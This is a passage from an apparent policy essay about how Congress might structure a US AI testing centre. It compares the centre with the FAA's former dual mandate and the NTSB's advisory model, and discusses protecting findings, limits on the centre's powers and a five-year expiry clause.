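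A bad mandate can last for decades once it is in law. In 1958 Congress told the aviation regulator that became the FAA to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. Critics long saw a conflict between the two aims, but Congress didn't remove the promotional role until 1996, after a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people. The House bill would similarly require the AI centre both to measure the risks of AI and to "ensure continued leadership" for the United States in AI research and development. Someone who wants to win an AI race may see no conflict there, but someone who wants a pause might prefer no founding law to one that makes US leadership part of the testers' job.

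Congress could reduce the conflict by protecting findings more strongly than policies. Elected politicians would still choose which dangers the centre studies, how much it spends and whether anyone may block a model. The testers would decide what a result shows, and would have to send it to Congress even if the White House disliked it. The NTSB works roughly this way. It publishes its conclusions and leaves the decision to others. A president could keep the right to dismiss the centre's director but have to give Congress written reasons, which would make a political dismissal more embarrassing.

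The same restraint makes a body less useful to people who want strict limits on AI. The NTSB has few enemies partly because it can't ground an aircraft. A testing centre that could stop a training run would have more effect while its supporters were in office, but the companies it stopped would have much more reason to push to abolish it once those supporters lost power.

An expiry date is another way to keep control, because it forces Congress to reconsider the mandate. The House bill's text of 16 June would end the centre's legal basis five years after enactment. If the bill became law in early 2027, it would lapse in early 2032, in the last year of the next presidential term. A president who disliked the centre could let the law expire by vetoing a renewal, and a delay in one chamber could have the same effect. Congress could instead require a public review every five years and keep the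 centre in place unless it voted for a change.
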